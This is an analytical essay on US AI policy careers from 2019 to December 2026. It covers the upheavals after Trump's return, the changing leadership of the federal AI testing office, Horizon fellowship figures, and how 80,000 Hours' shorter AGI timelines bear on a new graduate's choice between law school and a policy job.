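Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after the order took effect. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. RAND's contribution to Biden's order, whatever its size, lost most of its legal effect. The people who had worked on it still knew how to write such an order, but the new White House had little reason to consult them.

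Political appointees lost their jobs as usual when Biden's term ended. They included Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI and the clearest example of someone who had moved from CSET to real influence. Anyone following the 2019 advice should have expected this. The changes for career staff were much more unusual.

In February 2025, agencies dismissed roughly 25,000 employees on probation, the period when new federal workers have few rights of appeal. Courts ordered many of them reinstated, but higher courts paused some of those orders. Also in February, Trump directed OPM to end the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which was for people with new graduate degrees.

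Probation usually lasts a year, though lawyers generally need two years to gain full appeal rights. A law graduate who started studying in 2019 and joined an agency in autumn 2022 would have passed the two-year mark a few months before Trump took office. A fellow who had accepted a permanent agency job in spring 2024 would still have been on probation. The quick route into government therefore carried a risk that nobody had mentioned when recommending it, because it brought people in just before the purge of new employees. Anyone who took that route in 2022 and moved straight into a permanent job would have been as safe as the lawyer.

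Longer service gave less protection than before, too. On his first day, Trump revived a plan to move career staff who influence policy into a separate category, now called Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies can dismiss people in it without the usual procedures or appeals. OPM estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. It issued the final rule in February 2026.

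The category is aimed at the kind of post the 2019 advice was meant to lead to. Someone who followed 80,000 Hours' suggestion to remain an apolitical civil servant accepted less influence than a political appointee, but could expect to keep her job after an election. The new rule reduces her job protection because she influences policy. She may never be dismissed, but she has to consider that risk whenever she gives unwelcome advice.

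### Where people went

There is no public count of how many people from CSET or the fellowships left government in 2025, or how many the government dismissed. In most known cases, the person moved to another organisation in the same field.

Victoria Houed applied to the TechCongress fellowship in 2019, hoping to work on consumer protection, and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), she spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, a non-profit working to improve government. Roll Call does not report why she left the department. She told the newspaper that rank, committee and length of service had mattered more in Congress than good ideas, a lesson a person can learn in a post and use long after leaving it.

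More senior people had similar choices. Laurie Locascio, who directed the standards institute NIST, left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body. Elizabeth Kelly, head of the US AI Safety Institute, announced a few weeks later that she was leaving, and then joined Anthropic. Neither had come through the fellowships, but their moves support the old assumption that people with expertise in a technology can wait out an administration in a related job.

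Private money makes such moves possible. TechCongress's founder told Roll Call that two-thirds of its 140 fellows had moved into public service or non-profits. That is more than twice the 27% who became full-time congressional staff, presumably because it includes people in agencies and outside government. The figure covers eleven years, so it doesn't show whether 2025 was worse than other years.

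Brian O'Neil, a biosecurity specialist, won a Horizon fellowship for the executive branch in 2025. He was due to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, before moving to an agency, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*. A federal hiring freeze then in force may have been the reason. But Horizon had always let fellows spend their first year at a think tank, so his case alone doesn't prove that the freeze was the cause.

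### Horizon's later figures

The Horizon Institute for Public Service kept growing. It counted 27 fellows in 2025 and said it had helped more than 150 people into the field in three years. In an early 2026 job advertisement, it reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, including some in the White House, and was training another 35. That 2026 cohort was more than twice the size of the first.

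If these counts are right, nearly half of the 150 people were not fellows. Some presumably came through the Career Accelerator, a part-time online programme that Horizon started in April 2025, three months after the change of president. It offers training, mentors and grants of up to $100,000 to people at any career stage. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, the second cohort had 45 participants and Horizon had approved 15 grants. "Helped" can cover almost any degree of assistance, including a few sessions for someone who might have found a job anyway.

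The most impressive figure is that more than 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy or government work after their fellowship, including at the State Department and the Pentagon, according to the 2026 call for fellows that Binghamton University reprinted. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had made the same claim a year earlier, when it had fewer alumni, in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

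Horizon's claim is about the job each person took after the fellowship, which they may since have lost, so it may understate how much the upheaval of 2025 affected the fellows. An alumna who joined an agency in 2024 and lost her post the following February can still count as a success. The overall rate also changes slowly after a bad year. Suppose that 57 of the first 60 alumni (95%) found policy jobs, but only 16 of the next 20 (80%) did. The overall rate would still be 91%, and Horizon could repeat its claim unchanged.

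All these figures come from Horizon, which uses them to attract applicants and staff. They are useful evidence that hosts want its fellows and that most fellows want to stay in policy. A survey asking every alumnus where they worked in January 2025 and January 2026 would be better evidence of whether these careers last. Neither Horizon's figures nor such a survey would measure influence, because a person can work in policy for years without affecting it.

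Horizon's 2026 call also has a new senior track for people with at least 12 years' experience, including leadership experience. Horizon expects to place them in jobs such as project lead or adviser to senior officials, at a salary of $190,000 or more. The first fellows, from 2022, were still junior when attention came in 2023. Recruiting people who are already senior is quicker than waiting for those fellows to rise.

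### The testing office and its directors

The US AI Safety Institute was the federal office closest to the concerns behind the 2019 advice. Biden's administration had set it up inside NIST to test advanced models. In February 2025 its staff feared heavy job cuts, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head. Kelly said as she left that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. She was praising her colleagues, but if she was right, losing a few of them would have hurt the whole government's ability to assess AI.

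In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

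| Period | Head | Earlier career | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser in the Biden White House | Resigned |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Removed within days |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Senior posts in energy research, the Navy and the White House science office | Resigned |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | Engineering dean, then director of NIST | Still acting in November |

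Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to the company and says he lasted four days. The department's statement gives no reason, so it doesn't contradict these two accounts. Burns listed Anthropic on his public LinkedIn profile, so his work there was easy to find.

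His case counts against the 2019 article's advice, which favoured jobs at AI companies partly because people could probably move into government later. Burns was a researcher, not a policy specialist, but he had the technical background the office needed. He lost the job because his last employer was Anthropic. The company was a special case, since it was in open conflict with the administration. In June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic, and it took down two of its models because of a letter he had signed. A former employee of a company in better favour might have kept the post, but someone choosing an employer in 2019 could not have known which company that would be.

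The department replaced Burns with Fall, who had the conventional credentials. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, managed research for the Navy and handled defence programmes at the White House science office, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. His appointment is good evidence that long government experience keeps its value, but he resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but it still had no permanent director in November.

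The office's staff had meanwhile become much less able to publish their work. In June officials told the office to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October the White House planned to move three of the office's senior officials to work under Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

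The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described two views of that move. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the office more prominence and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and less than Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. Both views may prove right, and the fellows in Congress had accepted a similar trade-off in 2023.

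### Who ran AI policy by December 2026

In 2023 Venkatasubramanian said there was a sense that Congress would give AI only one chance, but the White House, at least, returned to the subject within three years. Trump began his term by promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 2026 his staff were preparing to check the most powerful models before release. The change was prompted by new models that could find security flaws in software extraordinarily quickly. Anthropic withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public.

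This was the kind of policy window that the early strategists had told people to prepare for, but most of the president's staff had reached their posts by other routes. His first advisers on AI, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors. As they withdrew in mid-2026, Lutnick took over much of the work. Axios judged that Lutnick's controls on Anthropic amounted to a licensing system that could later cover other companies. Jeff Alstott of RAND had proposed a licensing law in 2023, but Congress never passed one of that kind. Lutnick came close to creating a licensing system with the powers he already had as a cabinet secretary, though no published account connects him with Alstott's proposal.

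On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, joined it.

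Other departments followed. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force under Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. The Pentagon renamed its AI office, led by Cameron Stanley, the Super Intelligence Office. By early December, government officials were meeting AI companies about the voluntary safety accord Trump had signed with them in September. The companies promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

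As far as their public careers show, none of the leaders publicly named in late 2026 came through CSET, Open Philanthropy's fellowship or Horizon. These programmes were built to supply such officials, and 80,000 Hours had hoped for 20 senior officials with a background in advanced AI. The people appointed had become known through law, business, politics or earlier government service, and they had the president's confidence, which a fellowship cannot provide. People from the recommended routes do hold less senior posts. Horizon's alumni have taken jobs at the State Department and the Pentagon, and its fellows have served at the Commerce Department and in the White House. There is no public record of how many were still there in December 2026, or of whether any had a say in that year's decisions.

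Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press that the new arrangements, by putting intelligence and defence officials in charge, framed AI safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In 2023, Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji had expected Open Philanthropy's network to crowd out these subjects. If Toh is right, the subjects were crowded out after much of that network had left the White House, under officials who had their own reasons to put security first.

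### What kept its value

Expertise in AI held up best. In July 2026 Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could start work in executive offices as soon as possible. In the notice, reproduced in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), Horizon explained that policymakers kept running into a shortage of staff who understood AI and cybersecurity. Horizon's work depends on that shortage, so it has reason to stress it, but it also offered higher pay to fill it. Established professionals, typically with two to six or more years' experience, would earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, while Horizon's ordinary fellows, who need about three years' experience, get $130,000. The difference of 30% to 50% is a rough measure of how much Horizon values people who can be useful on the first day, though some of it surely reflects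 what cyber specialists earn elsewhere.

Horizon especially welcomed applications from former officials. It also preferred people with a current or past security clearance because they could start much sooner. Clearances had therefore kept their value well after the change of administration, but they were running out. A new employer can easily restore access for roughly two years after someone leaves government, and those who left with Biden in January 2025 were 18 months into that period when Horizon advertised. A president can also cancel clearances sooner. On his first day, Trump ordered agencies to revoke those of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a public letter about the 2020 election.

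Some contacts lost more value than others. Knowing Biden's staff helped little in the White House after January 2025, but knowing people in Congress still helped, especially for someone with friends in both parties. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, according to Engadget, so their staff will run the committees from January 2027. An aide who spent two years in the minority drafting bills that didn't pass may then find people more willing to return her calls, but only if she has kept in touch with them and stayed in the field.

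Job titles lost the most value while their holders' political opponents were in power. Buchanan's disappeared in a day, and the testing office changed its name twice in about sixteen months. But an old title can regain its value when the holder's party returns to power. Fall, Clayton and Kratsios all held senior posts in Trump's first administration, spent the Biden years outside the federal government and returned to higher or more prominent posts. Someone who served Biden may have the same opportunity under the next Democratic president, though that is a long wait for a person who thinks the decisive years for AI will come sooner.

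The effect of funding ties on reputation varied most with the audience. Republican senators and the Heritage Foundation took Horizon's fellows despite a connection to Open Philanthropy, and some of those fellows agreed with their hosts on China. But a connection to Anthropic was enough to end Burns's appointment within days. The difference may lie in how visible the job was, since reporters ask who used to pay the director of a federal AI office in the first week, while an aide can work for years before anyone asks.

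## How the advice changed as forecasts shortened

Between 2019 and 2026, 80,000 Hours came to expect advanced AI much sooner. Its advice changed less, and it still tells most newcomers to US policy to build career capital first.

### The revision of July 2023

The table compares the summary that 80,000 Hours posted in January 2019 with the one that 80,000 Hours published in July 2023.

| Point | January 2019 | July 2023 |
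|---|---|---|
| Subject of the policy | AI's long-term effects | Long-term effects and potentially catastrophic risks |
| What the roles offer | They "may one day allow" relevant work | They "may allow" it |
| Space for newcomers | Room for hundreds | Potentially room for hundreds |
| Risk of having little impact | A chance | A significant chance |
| Best long-term posts for foreigners | Some closed | Some much harder to get |

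Removing "one day" makes the roles sound less distant, though an editor might have cut the words for brevity. Most of the other changes only make the claims more cautious. The advice about what to do first is better evidence. 80,000 Hours still told readers that they could start with graduate study or a Defense Department job unrelated to AI, but added that, because interest in AI had grown, career capital directly related to AI or other emerging technology might be an advantage.

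The 2023 revision cited public attention as its reason, did not mention a nearer date for advanced AI, and left the footnote about 122 years in place. It therefore looks like a response to ChatGPT's publicity more than to a new forecast.

A broader career review from the same period supports this reading. 80,000 Hours advised people early in their careers to gather skills and contacts until a good opportunity came up, rather than aim for a specific high-impact job. The review described people who work their way up from a low-level government post, people who move in and out of government as subject experts, and people who take a government job because they see a chance to do good immediately. It did not generally recommend planning on the last of these paths. The charity was then still discouraging people from building a career around the next few years.

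### The forecast changes

In April 2025 the charity announced that it would put its active effort into helping people with the transition to AGI and do little or no new research on careers in other fields. The man who wrote the 2019 article helped write the announcement. One reason for the change, Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, was that AGI might plausibly exist by 2030.

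80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes the expected arrival of AGI as "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago." This is a rare direct statement of what staff believed in 2020, soon after they published the original advice. In 2025 they also thought they had a window to influence AGI before governments and companies settled the relevant laws and norms. They suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own best guess about when AGI would arrive, and consider plans that would produce results sooner.

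80,000 Hours has since moved the date back a little. It still wrote "by 2030" in December 2025, but changed this to "within the next decade" after January 2026. In a footnote, it says it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Its median could therefore fall in the early 2030s (if the chances for the earlier and later periods were 30% and 40%, for example) or well after 2035 (if they were 10% and 20%). A median about ten years away is a fair reading of the charity's position, though the page does not give one.

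### Career capital still comes first

In November 2025, seven months after the new strategy, 80,000 Hours published its guide to where in US AI policy to work. Its first piece of advice is to prioritise career capital and avoid "tunnel vision" about AI roles. An intern in Congress will spend much of her time answering phones, but she will learn how people in Washington talk and think, and may advance faster than someone in an AI job that doesn't teach this. She can then "cash out" by moving to a post closer to the problem.

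The guide also stresses policy windows, such as the one COVID-19 opened, when long-time biosecurity specialists suddenly became trusted advisers. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter readers a short version, *Many AI policy careers won't matter*. It again put career capital ahead of specialisation, and suggested jobs that produce something to show, such as a policy memo, or that teach a policy tool relevant to AI, such as export controls.

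In 2023 the charity thought career capital with some connection to AI might be an advantage. By the end of 2025 it expected AGI much sooner, but it was warning beginners not to specialise in AI too early.

80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who expect the most important decisions to come within three to five years. It advises them to work on AI earlier while still developing career capital, for example by choosing a short or part-time master's over a law degree, applying for a fellowship, or joining a congressional office. It adds that some career capital is often still worth having unless a person is highly confident of very short timelines, such as a fair likelihood of AGI by 2027.

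Three to five years from November 2025 meant late 2028 to late 2030. At the time, 80,000 Hours was calling AGI plausible by 2030, and it believed that the best time to act was before AI became very powerful. A reader who accepted both views had good reason to think that the exception in its policy guide applied to her. The charity had reorganised its own work around the possibility of AGI by 2030, but the guide treated that possibility as a special case.

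The two positions are easier to reconcile once it is clear how long building "career capital" should take. In 2019 the phrase covered a law degree followed by years of promotion. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, co-founder Benjamin Todd tells most people at the start of their careers to expect one to three years of building skills. That is compatible with AGI around 2030, unlike another decade of preparation, but someone who reads only "build career capital first" could choose either. The charity's newer career review adds to the ambiguity by calling the path to influence "long" and naming law degrees and PhDs among the useful qualifications, although the charity's November guide says PhDs are generally not worth the time for people interested in policy careers.

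### What forecasters expected in 2026

In a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd described three AI timelines he plans for. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within one to four years, and the automated systems then make perhaps five years of progress in a year or less. In the second, that automation comes in the early 2030s, further progress depends on building many more chips, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of that decade. The slowest is a plateau, in which current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and further progress requires new ones. Todd thinks a plateau is increasingly unlikely but still plans for it.

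Some people at AI companies expect the fast scenario. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for the charity's own podcast, reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd had also met forecasters with good records who gave about a 10% chance that automated AI research would begin in 2026. These estimates are only about AI research, and an AI system might be able to do that but not most other jobs.

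The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, are less certain than its title suggests. As Todd recalled it, their 80% interval runs from about 2027 to 2050, which leaves a 10% chance of a later date. If the yearly chance were constant, both ends of that interval would fit a median about seven years away. Todd also recalled that Ajeya Cotra had averaged over possible dates for the world becoming too strange to plan for and got ten years. With a constant yearly chance, that average also implies a median of about seven years. The agreement is partly luck, since both figures come from Todd's memory and Cotra made her estimate while writing about whether to get married.

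Cotra's median forecast was once 2050, but by 2026 that year was the late end of the *AI 2027* group's interval. Some forecasts are still much later, such as the 2023 survey's median of 2116 for the automation of all jobs.

### The timing model with shorter medians

The table applies the constant-chance model used for the 2019 forecasts, but starts in December 2026. Its medians of 24, 10 and 4 years roughly match Todd's slow, middle and fast scenarios. The last column shows how many times more valuable the slow route's eventual post must be to make up for the ten extra years.

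| Median | Year | 12-year route is in time | 2-year route is in time | Average number of 20 senior people in place | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 2050 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 14 | 1.3 times |
| 10 years | 2036 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 9 | 2 times |
| 4 years | 2030 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 3 | 5.7 times |

With the 2016 survey's median forecast of 45 years, the slow route was justified if it increased a person's influence by only 17%. With a ten-year median, it would have to double their influence. That is still defensible, since a senior official may well have twice the influence of a congressional aide. With a four-year median, the slow route would have to give them nearly six times the influence, and they would have only a one-in-eight chance of ever using it on the decision they had prepared for.

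Someone well along the slow route has a much better chance of being in time. A lawyer who started in 2019 and expects to be influential after 12 years has only five to go. Her chances of making it are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.42 for the three medians. She can't get back the years she has already spent, so the case for her leaving is far weaker than the case against someone else starting now.

### The case against starting a slow route now

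Todd, the charity's co-founder, rejects the old plan most clearly. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that when people had 40 years to work with, they could spend 10 or 20 of them building career capital and benefit from it in their fifties. He now thinks people should plan over something like five or ten years and give career capital less weight than before. He still sees some value in it, because he estimates that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive would make up for that year in roughly four or five.

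Todd's calculation slightly overstates the case for training. If the year of training produces nothing, someone with a five-year horizon has four years left at 1.2 times their original productivity. That gives 4.8 years' worth of work, less than the five they would have done by starting at once. A 20% gain takes six years to break even. The 30% gain Todd uses in his primer takes about four years and four months, so his general point still holds.

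By the same arithmetic, 12 years of preparation is hard to justify. In the primer, 80,000 Hours estimates that unusually good opportunities will continue for one to ten years after AGI, and suggests planning for the next 4 to 15 years as a whole. Someone who takes 12 years to become influential would have no time left at the short end of that range. At the long end she would have three years, and would have to do five times as much good in each to match 15 years of work without the preparation. Three years of law school are much easier to justify, because with a ten-year horizon they pay off if they make the remaining seven years at least 43% more valuable.

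Todd also argues that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is high now and will be low later. Companies have been adding computing power and research staff so quickly that these take up a growing share of the economy, and he expects them to hit limits between about 2028 and 2032. Roughly speaking, either AGI arrives before then or progress slows sharply. If so, a person who becomes useful in 2039 will have missed the most likely years.

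Suppose there is an even chance that the decisive moment comes within six years, and that otherwise the median is another 24 years away. Someone on a 12-year route would then have a 0.42 probability of being ready in time, and someone on a two-year route would have a 0.79 probability. The odds for the slow route are about the same as with a constant ten-year median, but by the end of 2032 people would know whether the decisive moment had come within the six years. If it hadn't, anyone still waiting could start a long course of preparation with reasonable confidence of finishing it in time.

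Slow preparation may also be unnecessary. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, because the field is small and few people combine technical and policy knowledge. Todd told Qureshi that it is very possible to get into policy and government roles in a couple of months without a background in AI. This is more plausible for getting a job than for gaining influence, although 80,000 Hours argues that decision-makers often defer to fairly junior experts.

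### What can be said for going slowly

Forecasts may be wrong. 80,000 Hours pushed its own date back within a year of reorganising around it, and Todd advises people to be ready for a world in which AGI has not arrived and there is still valuable work to do after 2040. This is a good reason to avoid staking everything on 2028, but a weaker reason to take the slow route, because AGI could also arrive earlier than forecast. A person who gives equal weight to the three medians in the table has an 84% chance of being in time after two years and a 42% chance after 12, so the later post must still be about twice as valuable to justify the wait.

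A stronger reply is that governments will go on making important decisions after AGI exists. This assumption helps the slow, 12-year route more than any other. Todd expects the most pivotal moments to come when companies or states first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures, which may be some time after anyone builds them. If the median forecast for AGI is four years away and the decisive moment comes five years after AGI, the 12-year route's chance of being in time rises from 0.13 to 0.30, and the gain needed to justify choosing it falls from 5.7 times to 3.4. With a gap of ten years, the chance reaches 0.71 and the gain needed falls to 1.4 times. The gain needed falls because the fast route's chance of being in time can't rise above 1.

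American opioid policy offers some evidence that late decisions matter. In its career review, 80,000 Hours recounts that Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, aimed mainly at prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally made fentanyl took over. Somebody had to notice that the first laws no longer fitted the problem. AI policy will probably need similar revision, and senior officials are better placed than aides to order it.

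But the comparison fails if AGI changes the government itself. AI systems may do much of the analysis for which officials once needed specialists, making knowledge gathered in the 2020s much less useful. Legal authority and the trust of colleagues should last longer, which favours people in senior posts. Todd also expects individuals to direct hundreds of digital workers, so someone in the right post could achieve more than any official can today. But if an early mistake takes decisions away from humans, seniority will be worth nothing, so the slow route depends partly on the first few years going tolerably well.

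The remaining reply is that different people should prepare for different dates. Qureshi summarises Todd's view that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different opportunities. A 22-year-old can do very little about decisions made in 2028, when a senior official could do a great deal, so it makes sense for the graduate to prepare for later dates. Todd's rule of thumb in the primer is that people under 24 should usually favour career capital, people over 30 should use the skills they have, and those aged 25 to 30 could do either.

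That is sound advice for a field, but it doesn't follow that a particular newcomer should choose the slowest path. If the estimate of 12 years is right, the lawyers who began in 2019 will reach influential posts in the early 2030s. Someone who starts law school in 2027 will mainly add to the supply from 2039 onward, and she would also be available in those years if she went to work now and stayed in the field.

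### A graduate's choice in December 2026

A 22-year-old American with no government experience who finishes college this month and wants to work on AI policy could start law school in the autumn, look for a fellowship, or take whatever policy job she can get.

She has just missed the best-known fellowship. Horizon's 2027 round, which was open to students and recent graduates, closed on 30 August, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). If the next round keeps the same calendar, she can apply in summer 2027, start in summer 2028 and move to a regular staff job a year later, nearly three years from now. The programme would otherwise suit her, since Rutgers University lists entry-level candidates among those Horizon wants and mentions no need for policy experience.

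The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers a much shorter fellowship. It lasts three months and paid ordinary fellows $15,000 in 2026, according to Rutgers University. Applications for that round closed on 2 February, so the next deadline may be only weeks away. But the programme is for professionals changing fields, so a new graduate would be an unusual choice.

A job in Congress would probably get her to an influential policy role as fast as Horizon would. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer can go from intern to such a role in two or three years, and most of these jobs require few formal credentials. Many offices will also be hiring when the new Congress begins in January. A fellowship is a faster route for an experienced engineer, but its advantages for this graduate are the training, the pay and a better chance of working on AI from the start. She can apply for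 it while working in a junior job in Congress.

Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator could help her with any of these choices. It offers training, mentors, help with applications, and introductions to hiring managers, and La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists graduate school among the goals the program supports. The current round runs online from September to May, and applications closed in June. But early in 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service was aiming for three or four cohorts a year, so she may not have to wait until next September.

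She should not count on the career grant of up to $100,000. Horizon planned to give somewhat more than $1 million a year to a pool of 100 to 150 participants. That averages roughly $7,000 to $10,000 each, though in practice the money probably goes in larger sums to a few. The programme's main attraction is that it takes almost none of her time. It may shorten her job search, but it does not provide a job.

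So the fast choices take her about three years, while law school and then working her way up through an agency take about 12. The table shows how late her median forecast must be for the slow choice to be better, depending on how much more she could do in the post it leads to.

| Influence of the later post compared with the earlier one | Slow route wins if her median is later than |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2042 |
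| 2 times | 2035 |
| 3 times | 2032 |
| 5 times | 2030 |

If she thinks 2036 is the middle of the range and expects a senior official to have twice an aide's influence, the two options are almost equal. If she instead uses the seven-year median that fits the *AI 2027* interval, the later post needs to be about two and a half times as valuable as the aide's.

These thresholds favor law school too much in one respect. They are based on her still being a junior aide in 2038 if she goes to work now, but she would probably have been promoted by then. If the lawyer ends up with three times a junior aide's influence, and the aide by then has twice what she started with, the date at which law school becomes the better choice moves from 2032 to 2035.

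In another respect they are too harsh, because the degree takes only three of the 12 years and she doesn't have to work her way up through an agency afterwards. She could graduate in 2030, join a committee as a lawyer and be influential by the middle of 2032, about two and a half years later than if she had started work at once. This plan is better if the degree makes her at least 19% more influential with a ten-year median, or at least 54% with a four-year median, and some law graduates surely gain 54%.

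How much she would gain is harder to predict than the table makes it seem. 80,000 Hours notes that 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. A famous law school may help her much more under some presidents than others.

With a median AGI forecast of ten years or less, the better plan is to look for a job in Congress or at a think tank now, join the Accelerator if a place opens, and apply to Horizon next summer. She can also apply to law school this winter, and accept a place if no policy job appears by spring or if a top school offers a large scholarship. Going straight to law school and then up through an agency makes sense if she expects the important decisions in the 2040s or later, or believes senior officials will still be making them a decade after AGI. Starting with a job also leaves her free to change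 her mind. If companies have hit Todd's limits by the end of 2032 and AGI still looks distant, she will be 28, with several years of experience and time for a law degree.
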